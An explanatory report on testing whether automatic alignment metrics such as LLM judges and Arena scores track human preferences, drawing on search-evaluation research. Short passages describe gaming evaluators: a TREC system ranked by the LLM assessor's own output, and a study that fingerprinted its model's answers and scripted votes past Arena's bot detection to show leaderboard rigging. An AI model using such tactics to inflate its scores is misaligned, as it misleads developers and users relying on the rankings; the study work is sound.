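# How to tell whether a cheap alignment metric tracks what people actually prefer

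## What cheap alignment metrics are, and how search research came to test its own measures

A cheap alignment metric is an automatic score that developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use in place of human judgments about which answers people prefer. "Alignment" here means only how closely a model's answers match what its users would choose. Developers can find out which of two versions of a model people prefer by showing them answers from both and counting their choices. A good metric gives the same result faster and at a small fraction of the price, but the score from a bad metric looks just as precise. To tell good metrics from bad ones, researchers use meta-evaluation, which tests the evaluation method itself rather than the systems it scores.

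Search-engine researchers have had a similar problem for decades. They score search engines with formulas because they cannot question a new group of searchers after every software change. Since the 1990s, they have developed ways to check whether those formulas are reliable. Much, but not all, of that work applies to language models.

### Why developers replace human judgments

The price of a human judgment depends on what the person has to judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an experiment on hate speech in TikTok comments, a quick category label cost about 8 cents from a person and about a tenth of a cent from the language model GPT-5.2. For evaluating the output of LLM applications, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough figures for a thousand judgments of more than $1,000 and several days with humans, and $10 to $50 and a few hours with an LLM.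 *Metric Match* (2026) cites much higher rates for specialists, up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, and some labelling tasks take several hours.

Ranking models also takes many judgments. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 8,000 votes per model on the public website of the same name, where visitors compare two models' answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such live voting costs too much to guide model development. A team that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a smaller body of data) may produce a new version every few days, and votes on the old version do not apply to the new one.

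The most common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that reads a prompt and one or two answers, then scores the answer or picks the better of the two. Another is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to give an answer a numerical score. Simpler formulas compare an answer with a reference text, but they do poorly on open-ended requests, where no set of reference texts can cover all the good answers.

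A reward model can be only slightly closer to human opinion than an LLM judge, even though it is trained on human comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) got some of its preference labels from LLM judges, which followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators.

### How verdicts become a score for a model

Ranking LLM systems requires combining judgments of many answers. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide an automatic ranking method into four parts: the prompts, the judging model, the type of judgment (a comparison of two answers, for example) and the rule that combines the judgments. Three well-known metrics combine these parts differently.

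AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a fixed reference model both answer each one, and an LLM judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities, as a percentage, is the model's win rate, so a model that ties with the reference scores 50. Because LLM judges tend to favor long answers, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the difference in length, and then set that term to zero. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

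*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts drawn from 200,000 that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, an LLM judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the tested model's answer and a reference model's answer on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because LLM judges can favor an answer based on its position. Testing a model therefore takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

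*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations with chatbots. For each task, the judge gets a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay has the length the user asked for. The benchmark has two scores. For the first, the judge grades each answer alone, from 1 to 10. For the second, it compares the tested model with three reference models of different strength and awards +1 for "much better", +0.5 for "slightly better", 0 for a tie and the corresponding negative values for losses.

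Their developers justify all three metrics by their correlation with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, which come from visitors' votes. The site began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a group of university researchers, later took the name LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side without the models' names. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the names only afterwards. The site had more than 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026).

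To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each model *m* a strength ξ(*m*) and assumes that

P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(*m′*) − ξ(*m*))).

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most language models on the site don't change between votes, and Arena found that Bradley-Terry scores were much more stable. Arena's Bradley-Terry version counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

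Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to get the scores it displays, a step it calls purely cosmetic. The site's code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), also uses powers of 10 instead of powers of e, so a gap of *d* points gives the higher-scoring model a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The gaps between leading models are small despite the four-digit scores. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, the top model has 1,124 points and the tenth has 1,061. By the formula, people would prefer the top model's answer to the tenth's about 59% of the time.

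An Arena score is therefore an estimate from a statistical model, and it depends on which terms that model includes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session and noticed that voters there favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the calculation now includes a term to account for each bias.

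### The test collection

In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, a lecture on search evaluation, Sakai recalls an old proposal for the ideal test of a retrieval system, which was to pick library patrons at random as they enter and find out how much they would have paid to use the system. Nobody can do that for every change to a search engine, so researchers use a test collection instead, a method that goes back to the Cranfield experiments on aeronautics papers in the 1960s.

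A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics, and relevance judgments. A topic is a written statement of what a searcher wants to know. At TREC, an annual evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each participating team runs its search engine on all the topics and submits a ranked list of documents for each one. Together, these lists are called a run. Human assessors then judge documents for relevance. One TREC definition counts a document as relevant if it has any information that the assessor would use to write a report on the topic. A formula is then used to compute a score from the run and the judgments.

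A widely used formula is nDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each document has a gain *g* that depends on its relevance, for example 3 for a highly relevant document, 1 for a marginal one and 0 for an irrelevant one. The formula divides each gain by a number that grows with the document's rank *r*, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering:

nDCG = Σ g(r)/log₂(r + 1) ÷ Σ g\*(r)/log₂(r + 1),

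where g\* stands for the gains in the ideal list. Suppose a topic has one highly relevant and one marginal document, and a search engine puts the marginal one first, an irrelevant one second and the highly relevant one third. Its total is 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 3/2 = 2.5. The ideal order gives 3/1 + 1/1.58 = 3.63, so the score is 0.69.

Voorhees (2002) argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that test collections cost less than experiments with users and give researchers more control. They still take work to build. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) mention one estimate of six contractors working for two to four weeks on a single TREC task, which typically has only a few tens of judged queries. Once the judgments exist, though, researchers can reuse them to score a new search engine on the same topics in seconds.

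### Why researchers began to test the measures

Every step of this procedure rests on an assumption. One is that searchers lose interest at the rate given by nDCG's logarithm as they read down the list. Another, built into the gains, is that a highly relevant document is worth three marginal ones. The judgments also depend on the assessor, since another would have judged some documents differently. Test collections drew fierce criticism from the start, and their defenders needed evidence.

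Much of that evidence compares two rankings of the same systems, usually with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (assuming no ties). Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If people rank four models A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A metric that ranks them B, A, C, D also gets 0.67, although it puts the wrong model first. Each misordered pair also lowers tau by the same amount, whether the two systems are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

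Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, used rank correlation to test how much the ranking of search engines depends on who judges the documents. Different sets of judgments produced very similar rankings, despite substantial disagreement about individual documents. A NIST slide, TREC's *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, gives an average tau of 0.938, which means that about three pairs of systems in a hundred changed order. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, compared the measures themselves and found that some common ones led to wrong conclusions more often than others on the same number of queries.

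These studies concern reliability, which means that a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it, for example with another assessor or another sample of queries. Validity means that it measures what one intends to measure. Thomas and colleagues describe a failure of validity in the early years of TREC's web track, when several teams tried using the links between pages to improve their rankings and concluded that links did not help or even did harm. Links are extremely useful in web search, but TREC's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent what people do on the web, so more topics of the same kind would have confirmed the wrong conclusion.

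An LLM judge that always picked the longer answer would likewise be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of quality. But a metric whose results change at random from one run to the next cannot validly measure anything.

### What carries over to language models

The parts of a search experiment have close counterparts in the evaluation of language models.

| Search research | Language models |
|---|---|
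| Topic | Prompt |
| Run (one system's ranked lists for all topics) | Model (its answers to all prompts) |
| Relevance judgment on a document | Preference label on a pair of answers |
| Assessor | Human annotator, or the LLM judge that replaces one |
| Measure, such as nDCG | Win rate, average score or Bradley-Terry score |
| Searcher | User |

*DSArena* (2026), a study of LLMs that carry out data analyses, shows the correspondence in practice. Three LLM judges voted on 500 pairs of analyses in the same blinded format as human users. The study measured item-level agreement by counting how often each judge agreed with the human vote on a pair. To measure system-level agreement, it computed one Bradley-Terry leaderboard from the human votes and one from each judge's votes, then correlated the rankings.

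The analogy with search is weakest on the reuse of judgments. If an assessor judged a document relevant ten years ago, that judgment still applies when a new search engine finds the document. Even in search there are gaps, because TREC assessors judge only a pool of the documents that the runs return. But a new language model writes new answers that nobody has judged. A preference label is even less reusable than a judgment of a single text, since it compares two particular answers. An LLM judge therefore has to supply the judgments itself, while nDCG only adds up judgments that people have made.

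The other weak point is that the evaluator can be too similar to the system it evaluates. Thomas and colleagues observe that a search engine and its evaluation both predict how good a result is, and that the evaluation is useful only while its predictions are better. For decades this was easy to ensure, because the search engine was a program with less than a second to respond and the evaluators were people with days to spend. LLM judges remove much of that advantage. At TREC in 2024, when participants knew that an LLM-based tool called UMBRELA would be used for assessment, two researchers submitted a system that sorted its results by UMBRELA's output. It scored well, as expected, but the score didn't measure whether searchers would have liked the results. In AlpacaEval, the judge and the reference model are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the models being tested are also LLMs. Developers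 can also train a model on the verdicts of the judge that will later score it.

### An example to follow

The tests are easier to follow on a single example, so this report uses an invented metric. A team is fine-tuning a model and wants to know, after each round, whether people would prefer the new version to the previous one. It plans to use an LLM judge to decide. The judge is given a prompt and two models' answers, and picks the better answer. Each pair is judged twice, once in each order, and counts as a tie if the verdicts conflict. A model's score is its average win rate against the other models in the test.

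To test whether the judge suits this role, the team assembles six models and 500 prompts. Six models form 15 pairs, which makes 7,500 possible comparisons. At the rough prices above, one human vote on each would cost more than $7,500, while the judge's 15,000 verdicts, two per comparison, would cost between $150 and $750. The team could obtain a high tau on these six models and still learn little about its actual decision, because two successive versions of one model may differ far less than any two of the six. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found this mismatch in research on LLM judges generally. Researchers validate the judges in a setting that differs substantially from the one in which developers use them.

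## Decide what the metric is for and collect human judgments to test it against

A metric can be good enough for one decision but not for another. A rough score may be enough to discard the worst of ten training runs, but choosing between the two best requires a metric that responds to small differences. A developer who wants to know why a model failed on particular prompts needs correct verdicts on single answers, even if the metric ranks whole models well. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft measure agreement on pairs of results to see whether an evaluation can support experiments, and accuracy on single results to see whether it can support debugging.

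The team in the example wants to know whether to replace one version of its model with the next, so it needs a metric that works on similar models. It also has to define the preference it wants to measure. Thomas and colleagues call this step the hardest and most important part of assessing validity, and they ask for a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently. "The answer people prefer" is too vague because it doesn't specify who the people are, what they are asking about or how carefully they check. Someone who glances at two answers to a tax question may prefer the tidy, confident one, then change their mind after looking up the rule. A metric could track the first preference closely but the second poorly.

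The team defines the preferred answer as the one the prompt's writer would rather have received, after reading both answers in full and checking any fact they would act on. It adds examples of bad answers and rules for unclear cases, such as a polite refusal of a harmless request. Thomas and colleagues have found that it is often easiest to start with bad examples.

### Gold, silver and bronze assessors

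Few developers can ask the author of every prompt to judge the responses, so they have to decide who can judge instead. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, divided the assessors of a search test collection into three classes. Gold assessors wrote the topics and were experts in the task. Silver assessors were experts but judged topics that other people had written. Bronze assessors were neither authors nor experts. The three groups had low agreement on which documents were relevant, and the search engines' scores and rankings changed slightly but consistently depending on which group's judgments were used.

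A paid rater who compares answers to other people's prompts is usually bronze, and a physician who does the same with medical prompts is silver. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are harder to classify. They write their own prompts, so they know what they meant, as a gold assessor does. But some are only trying out the models, and the site doesn't check whether voters can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Thomas and colleagues count LLM judges as third parties, along with silver and bronze assessors, because their judgments are also guesses about what the person with the need would want.

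How well a metric appears to track human preferences can depend on the assessors' expertise. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores long AI-written research reports that answer computer science questions. Experts first judged reports on existing questions close to their own field, then reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The LLM judge's overall score agreed with the experts' preferences on 65.0% of report pairs for the existing questions and 57.3% for their own. The researchers conclude that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

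These percentages are weak evidence, because they come from only 60 and 75 pairs, and a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The second setting also used different questions and one different AI system. A follow-up gives the conclusion some support. When experts reviewed cases where the judge had disagreed with them about a report's relevance, they accepted the judge's verdict significantly more often on the existing questions than on their own questions.

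### How much people disagree

Voorhees (1998) found that search engine rankings hold up when assessors disagree. Three people independently judged documents for each of 48 TREC topics, and their judgments overlapped by only about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical judgments. Picking one assessor for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets of judgments, and Voorhees ranked the search engines by a sample of these sets.

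One reason the rankings barely moved is that a strict assessor lowers every search engine's scores. Another is that disagreements about single documents partly cancel out over many topics. However, Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor, and that only comparisons between systems are meaningful.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment with modern search engines. Eight academics judged documents for 43 topics on a four-grade scale. They had no description of what the searcher wanted, so a query like "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or a film. Overlap with the original judgments fell to 0.15, although it was close to Voorhees's figure when the researchers merged the four grades into two. The search engine rankings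 from the two sets of judgments still correlated at 0.897.

But some systems built on language models changed rank considerably, and some pairs swapped places despite a large difference in score. Parry and colleagues suspect that newer systems fit the original assessors' opinions because researchers have tuned search engines on this collection for years. A language model trained on one group's preferences could similarly lose rank when another group judges it.

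People also contradict themselves. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched TREC collections for pairs of near-identical documents that the same assessor had judged for the same topic. Where the assessor had marked at least one of the pair relevant, the two judgments differed in 15 to 24% of cases, depending on the collection. Inconsistency tended to grow with the time between judgments. In one web collection, assessors had judged an average of 457 other documents between copies they judged differently, compared with 207 between copies they judged the same.

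Preference labels are no more consistent. For four benchmarks of AI-written research reports, Hwang and colleagues list how often human judges agreed with each other and how often the automatic score agreed with the judges.

| Benchmark | Human with human | Metric with human |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |

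The rows are not directly comparable. On ScholarQA-CS2, agreement between experts rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Agreement also rises when the benchmark compares only three systems of clearly different quality.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the models, which write a different answer each time. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed raters five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with every pair from the same two models. The raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. A label on one pair of answers is therefore weak evidence about which model a person would prefer on that prompt.

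### Can open voting serve as the reference?

Arena's votes are the usual human reference for chatbot metrics, so errors in those votes affect judgments about the metrics. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much bad votes could change the rankings. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes to imitate visitors who don't care how they vote. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking.

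That result probably overstates the danger from careless voters. Random votes pull every model's win rate toward one half, so on average they should narrow the gaps between models and leave the order mostly unchanged. One of the three models fell from 39th to 41st place with 5% random votes but rose to 34th with 10%, which looks like chance in a small dataset. The three together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, and Arena had about two million votes by then.

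Dishonest votes are more worrying because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that recognizes a developer's own model by checking the probability that model assigns to each word of an answer. It identified more than 90% of the answers from each of the three models. If 10% of the votes came from someone who always voted for the recognized model, that model rose four to nine places. To show that the attack was practical, they got an automated script past Arena's bot detection and cast 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

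Bad votes are also hard to remove afterwards, because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and no time limit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Removing votes that disagree with other people's would therefore remove many sincere ones. The researchers suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of models with other people's, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers.

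None of this measures how many Arena votes are bad, and Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate the number. A team that relies on Arena's ranking should at least check it against a smaller set of labels from people it recruited itself. Arena also shows some models far more often than others.

### One overall preference or several ratings

A rater can say which answer is better overall or rate separate qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Whether a metric passes its test can depend on which kind of judgment you collect. The overall ScholarQA-CS2 score is the average of four component scores: how many of the necessary points a report covers (answer recall), how much of the report addresses the question (answer relevance), how many claims have full support from their citations (citation recall), and how many citations support their claims (citation precision).

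Hwang and colleagues compared each component with the experts' overall preference, then with the experts' own ratings of the same quality. These are the results for experts judging questions near their field:

| Component score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with ratings of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
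| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The answer recall score tracks what it is meant to measure reasonably well, but someone who tested it only against overall preference would reject it, because 25% is worse than guessing at random among a win, a loss and a tie. A developer could just as easily make the reverse mistake of validating a completeness score against ratings of completeness and then using it to choose the model that people prefer, although the experts' preferences hardly followed it.

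The experts also differed in how they combined the qualities. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and recall most closely, while another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. An average across such experts describes the group but may not match any one of them.

Rating qualities separately also takes longer. Ranking three reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes, and rating their separate qualities as well brought the total to about 90. The main experiment needed 400 of the shorter rankings, or roughly $10,000 of work at the average wage of $31 an hour. The team in the example needs only the overall preference for its decision. If the judge fails the test, ratings of separate qualities on a small sample could help explain why.

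### The noise ceiling

On DeepResearch Bench, the metric agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. A metric that makes many mistakes can still do this, because the human labels contain mistakes too.

Suppose that for each pair of answers there is a majority preference, the one that most people in the target group would express, and that a single label matches it with probability 0.8. Two labellers agree if both match the majority or both miss it, so they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Now suppose a metric matches the majority preference with probability *m*. It agrees with a single label when both are right or both are wrong:

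agreement = 0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.2 + 0.6*m*.

If a single labeller picks the majority preference 80% of the time, even a perfect metric would agree with single labels only 80% of the time. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A metric that agrees with single labels 71% of the time is right about the majority preference 85% of the time, since (0.71 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.85. That makes it more accurate than one labeller but less accurate than a majority vote among three, which is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time.

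The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one labeller's mistake doesn't make a mistake by another labeller or the metric more likely. It also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which isn't true of real pairs. If everyone agrees on 36% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, two labellers still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68), but no metric can be expected to agree with single labels more often than that. Human agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any ceiling on the metric's agreement between 68% and 80%. To narrow the range, a developer needs several labels on the same pairs, which show whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few hard cases.

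A judge with 85% accuracy can still lead a team to the wrong decision. Suppose people prefer the new version of a model on 48% of prompts, so the team should keep the old one. If the judge errs on 15% of prompts regardless of which version is better, it will pick the new version on 0.48 × 0.85 + 0.52 × 0.15 = 48.6% of prompts, and the team will still keep the old one. If all the errors favor the new version, perhaps because its answers are longer, the judge will pick it on 63% of prompts, and the team will wrongly switch. A consistent bias like this doesn't cancel out over many prompts the way labellers' random mistakes tend to.

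The majority judgment can also differ from what the metric is meant to measure. If most raters skim and miss the same factual error, a metric that always matches the majority will miss it too.

### When the judge and the raters disagree

Thomas and colleagues argue that a low agreement rate between an LLM judge and paid raters is not, on its own, evidence against the judge. The disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, and paid raters are third parties just as the judge is. Only comparing both with gold assessments can show which is wrong. They point to earlier work on search results in which an LLM agreed with gold labels more often than third-party human judges did.

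The argument is sound, but it applies less to preferences than to relevance. A hired assessor can be wrong about what a searcher needed. If the target is what a model's users prefer, and the raters are a fair sample of those users judging prompts like their own, their votes are direct evidence of those preferences. Any one rater may click the wrong button, but a judge that consistently disagrees with a large sample of them is failing at its task. The argument applies fully when raters stand in for someone else, as when students judge answers to a lawyer's question.

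You can also sometimes tell which side of a disagreement is wrong without gold labels. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers got LLMs to label a document relevant by adding the words of the query to it, or a statement that it was relevant. These additions don't make the document more useful to the searcher, so the LLM is wrong to change its label because of them.

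Gold assessors are fallible too. They contradict themselves, as Scholer and colleagues found, and a real user's reaction may measure something other than the developer's goal, as OpenAI learned from thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o. Even so, a small gold sample is the best available check on the LLM judge and the paid raters. The team can take 100 prompts and ask the people who wrote them to assess pairs on which the judge and the raters disagree. If the writers agree with the judge on most of these pairs, the raters are the weaker reference. The writers should also see some pairs on which the judge and the raters agree, because both may make the same mistake.

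### Practical choices in collecting labels

**Ties.** Raters should be able to mark two answers as equally good, since a forced choice turns indifference into noise. The team should decide how to count ties before it sees the results, because this choice alone changed agreement on ScholarQA-CS2 by 28 points. "Both are bad" should be a separate option from a tie, because its meaning changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. Labels for which answer is better therefore seem to stay valid longer than labels for whether an answer is acceptable. A team that needs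 acceptability labels can have people judge a few unchanged pairs in every round to measure how far their standards have moved.

**Repeated labels.** For ranking models on a fixed budget, one label on each of many prompts is usually better than several labels on a few, because a second label on the same prompt reduces only rater noise, not the variation between prompts. But the team needs some repeated labels to estimate the noise ceiling. If it gets a second label on 300 random pairs and finds 68% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about five points either way. Under the assumptions above, the judge's 71% agreement with single labels then implies that it matches the majority preference between 81% and 91% of the time, and allowing for error in the 71% would widen that range. The team should also show each rater a few pairs twice, well apart and with the answers in the opposite order,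 to see how often raters contradict themselves.

**Prompts.** The prompts should be a random sample of what users actually ask. It is tempting to select the ones that produce clear preferences. Ghosh and colleagues offer a way to find them, which is to sample several answers from each of two models and compute

separability = max(*s*(A,A), *s*(B,B)) − *s*(A,B),

where *s*(A,A) is the average similarity between two answers from model A, and *s*(A,B) the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. The value is high when at least one model is consistent and the two models differ from each other. Raters gave more consistent preferences on prompts with high separability. But a set made up only of such prompts exaggerates how often users would notice a difference. As Zhao and colleagues point out, split votes on a prompt are information too, because they may show that the models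 do equally well on it. If the team selects prompts this way to save money, it should record how often each kind occurs in real use and weight the results accordingly.

Raters from different groups have different opinions, and Thomas and colleagues note that experts can judge quality differently from novices. If half of a product's users are programmers and none of the raters are, more labels will not make up for it. The team should recruit raters in roughly the proportions of its users, hide the models' names, randomize which answer appears first, and record who gave each label and when. It can then check whether the judge agrees with one group of users much more than with another, which a single average would hide.

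## Compare the metric with people on single answers, on rankings and on close pairs

Once the team has human labels, it can check whether the judge agrees with people on individual pairs of answers, or whether the judge ranks models in the same order as people do. A judge can pass one check and fail the other. The team also needs to check the rankings on models as similar to each other as its own successive versions.

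### Agreement on single answers

Accuracy on pairs is the share of answer pairs on which the metric picks the answer people picked. As the ScholarQA-CS2 results showed, it depends heavily on how the analyst treats ties. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine models. They kept only votes in which people had picked a winner, but the judges could call a tie and did so on 12 to 22% of the pairs. Counting every tie as a miss makes a cautious judge look worse than one that guesses, while dropping ties makes a judge that calls a tie on every hard pair look better than it is. The safest approach is to report accuracy on the pairs where the judge picked a winner, together with the share of ties.

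Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, which is the agreement you would expect if the metric and the people chose independently, each using every label at their actual rate. In Han and Kim's study, the median kappa was 0.22, ranging from 0.05 for Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, Luna matched roughly 54% of votes on the pairs where it named a winner, and Flash-Lite about 70%.

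Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a person each call 90% of answers acceptable, and they agree on 90% of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. If each had called half the answers acceptable, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. With pairs, kappa also depends on how the analyst labels the options. Suppose people prefer model A on 90% of prompts and a judge always picks A. If the labels are "A" and "B", kappa is 0. If they are "left" and "right" and the positions are random, kappa is 0.80, although the judge's verdicts contain no information about individual prompts.

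Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales, where a 1 against a 5 counts as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Skewed labels distort it too, because when nearly all ratings are the same, a few disagreements lower alpha a lot. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026), a study of texts that language models rewrote in another writer's style, French raters found almost no factual errors. Their alpha was 0.68 for factual accuracy and 0.95 for style, although style is more subjective.

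Alpha can also mislead if the analyst adds the metric to the pool of raters. With three people and one metric, half of the rater pairs contain only people, so good agreement among them partly hides a poor metric. Alpha also falls when a judge scores every answer one point too high, even though this doesn't change which answer it ranks first.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) suits metrics that score each answer, such as reward models, when people have labelled the answers good or bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The usual mistake is to pool all prompts. If every model answers the easy prompts well and the hard ones badly, a score that reflects only how easy the prompt is gets an AUC of 1, but it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Comparing good and bad answers within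 each prompt avoids this. AUC also doesn't show where to put the cut-off, so a developer who wants to discard bad answers has to test that separately.

The choice of statistic can change which metric looks best. Jangra and de Wynter tested 32 metrics in ten languages, and LLM judges correlated clearly better with the human ratings than simpler metrics did. They then fitted a regression to predict the human ratings from each metric's output, and placed its accuracy on new data on a scale from always predicting the average rating to the level of agreement among the human raters. On this scale, metrics that compare strings or embeddings (numerical representations of a text) captured style at least as well as the strongest LLM judges. The scale also makes results from different tasks comparable, unlike raw correlations.

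### Comparing two rankings of models

Kendall's tau needs an adjustment when either ranking has ties. The usual version is

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite order, T the number tied only in the metric's ranking, and U the number tied only in the human ranking. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D. A metric that ties B with C and gets the other five pairs right scores 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. A metric that guessed on that pair would get either 1 or 0.67, an average of 0.83. Tau-b therefore favors a metric that leaves close calls open, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but unhelpful to a developer who has to pick one of two versions.

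Many developers report Spearman's rank correlation instead of Kendall's tau, and it usually gives a higher number for the same data. One ranking method that Gao and colleagues tested scored 0.91 on Spearman's correlation and 0.78 on tau. A Spearman correlation in one announcement therefore can't be compared directly with a tau in another.

Since tau doesn't penalize a mistake at the top of the ranking more than one at the bottom, search researchers also use a variant, tau_AP, which does:

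tau_AP = 2/(n − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1.

The sum runs from rank 2 to rank n of the metric's ranking, and C(i) counts the models above rank i that people also place above the model at rank i. For the four models above, a metric gets 0.78 if it swaps the last two models, 0.67 if it swaps the middle two, and 0.33 if it swaps the first two. Plain tau is 0.67 in all three cases.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the two lists at every depth. If A(d) is the share of models that the two top-*d* lists have in common, then

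RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d),

where p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall with depth. RBO works even if the lists contain different models. But it has no fixed value for chance. With p = 0.8, two lists that rank the same four models in exactly opposite order still get 0.60, so RBO is better for long leaderboards than for small tests.

Machine translation researchers often use pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the metric puts in the right order. Without ties it equals (tau + 1)/2. It treats each pair as simply right or wrong, even when the human result was nearly a toss-up. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the two sources are. For each pair of models, a program repeatedly shuffles which model produced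 which output. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give the first model at least as large a lead as it really had. A p-value near 0 means that the first model is clearly better, near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that there is no difference. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|.

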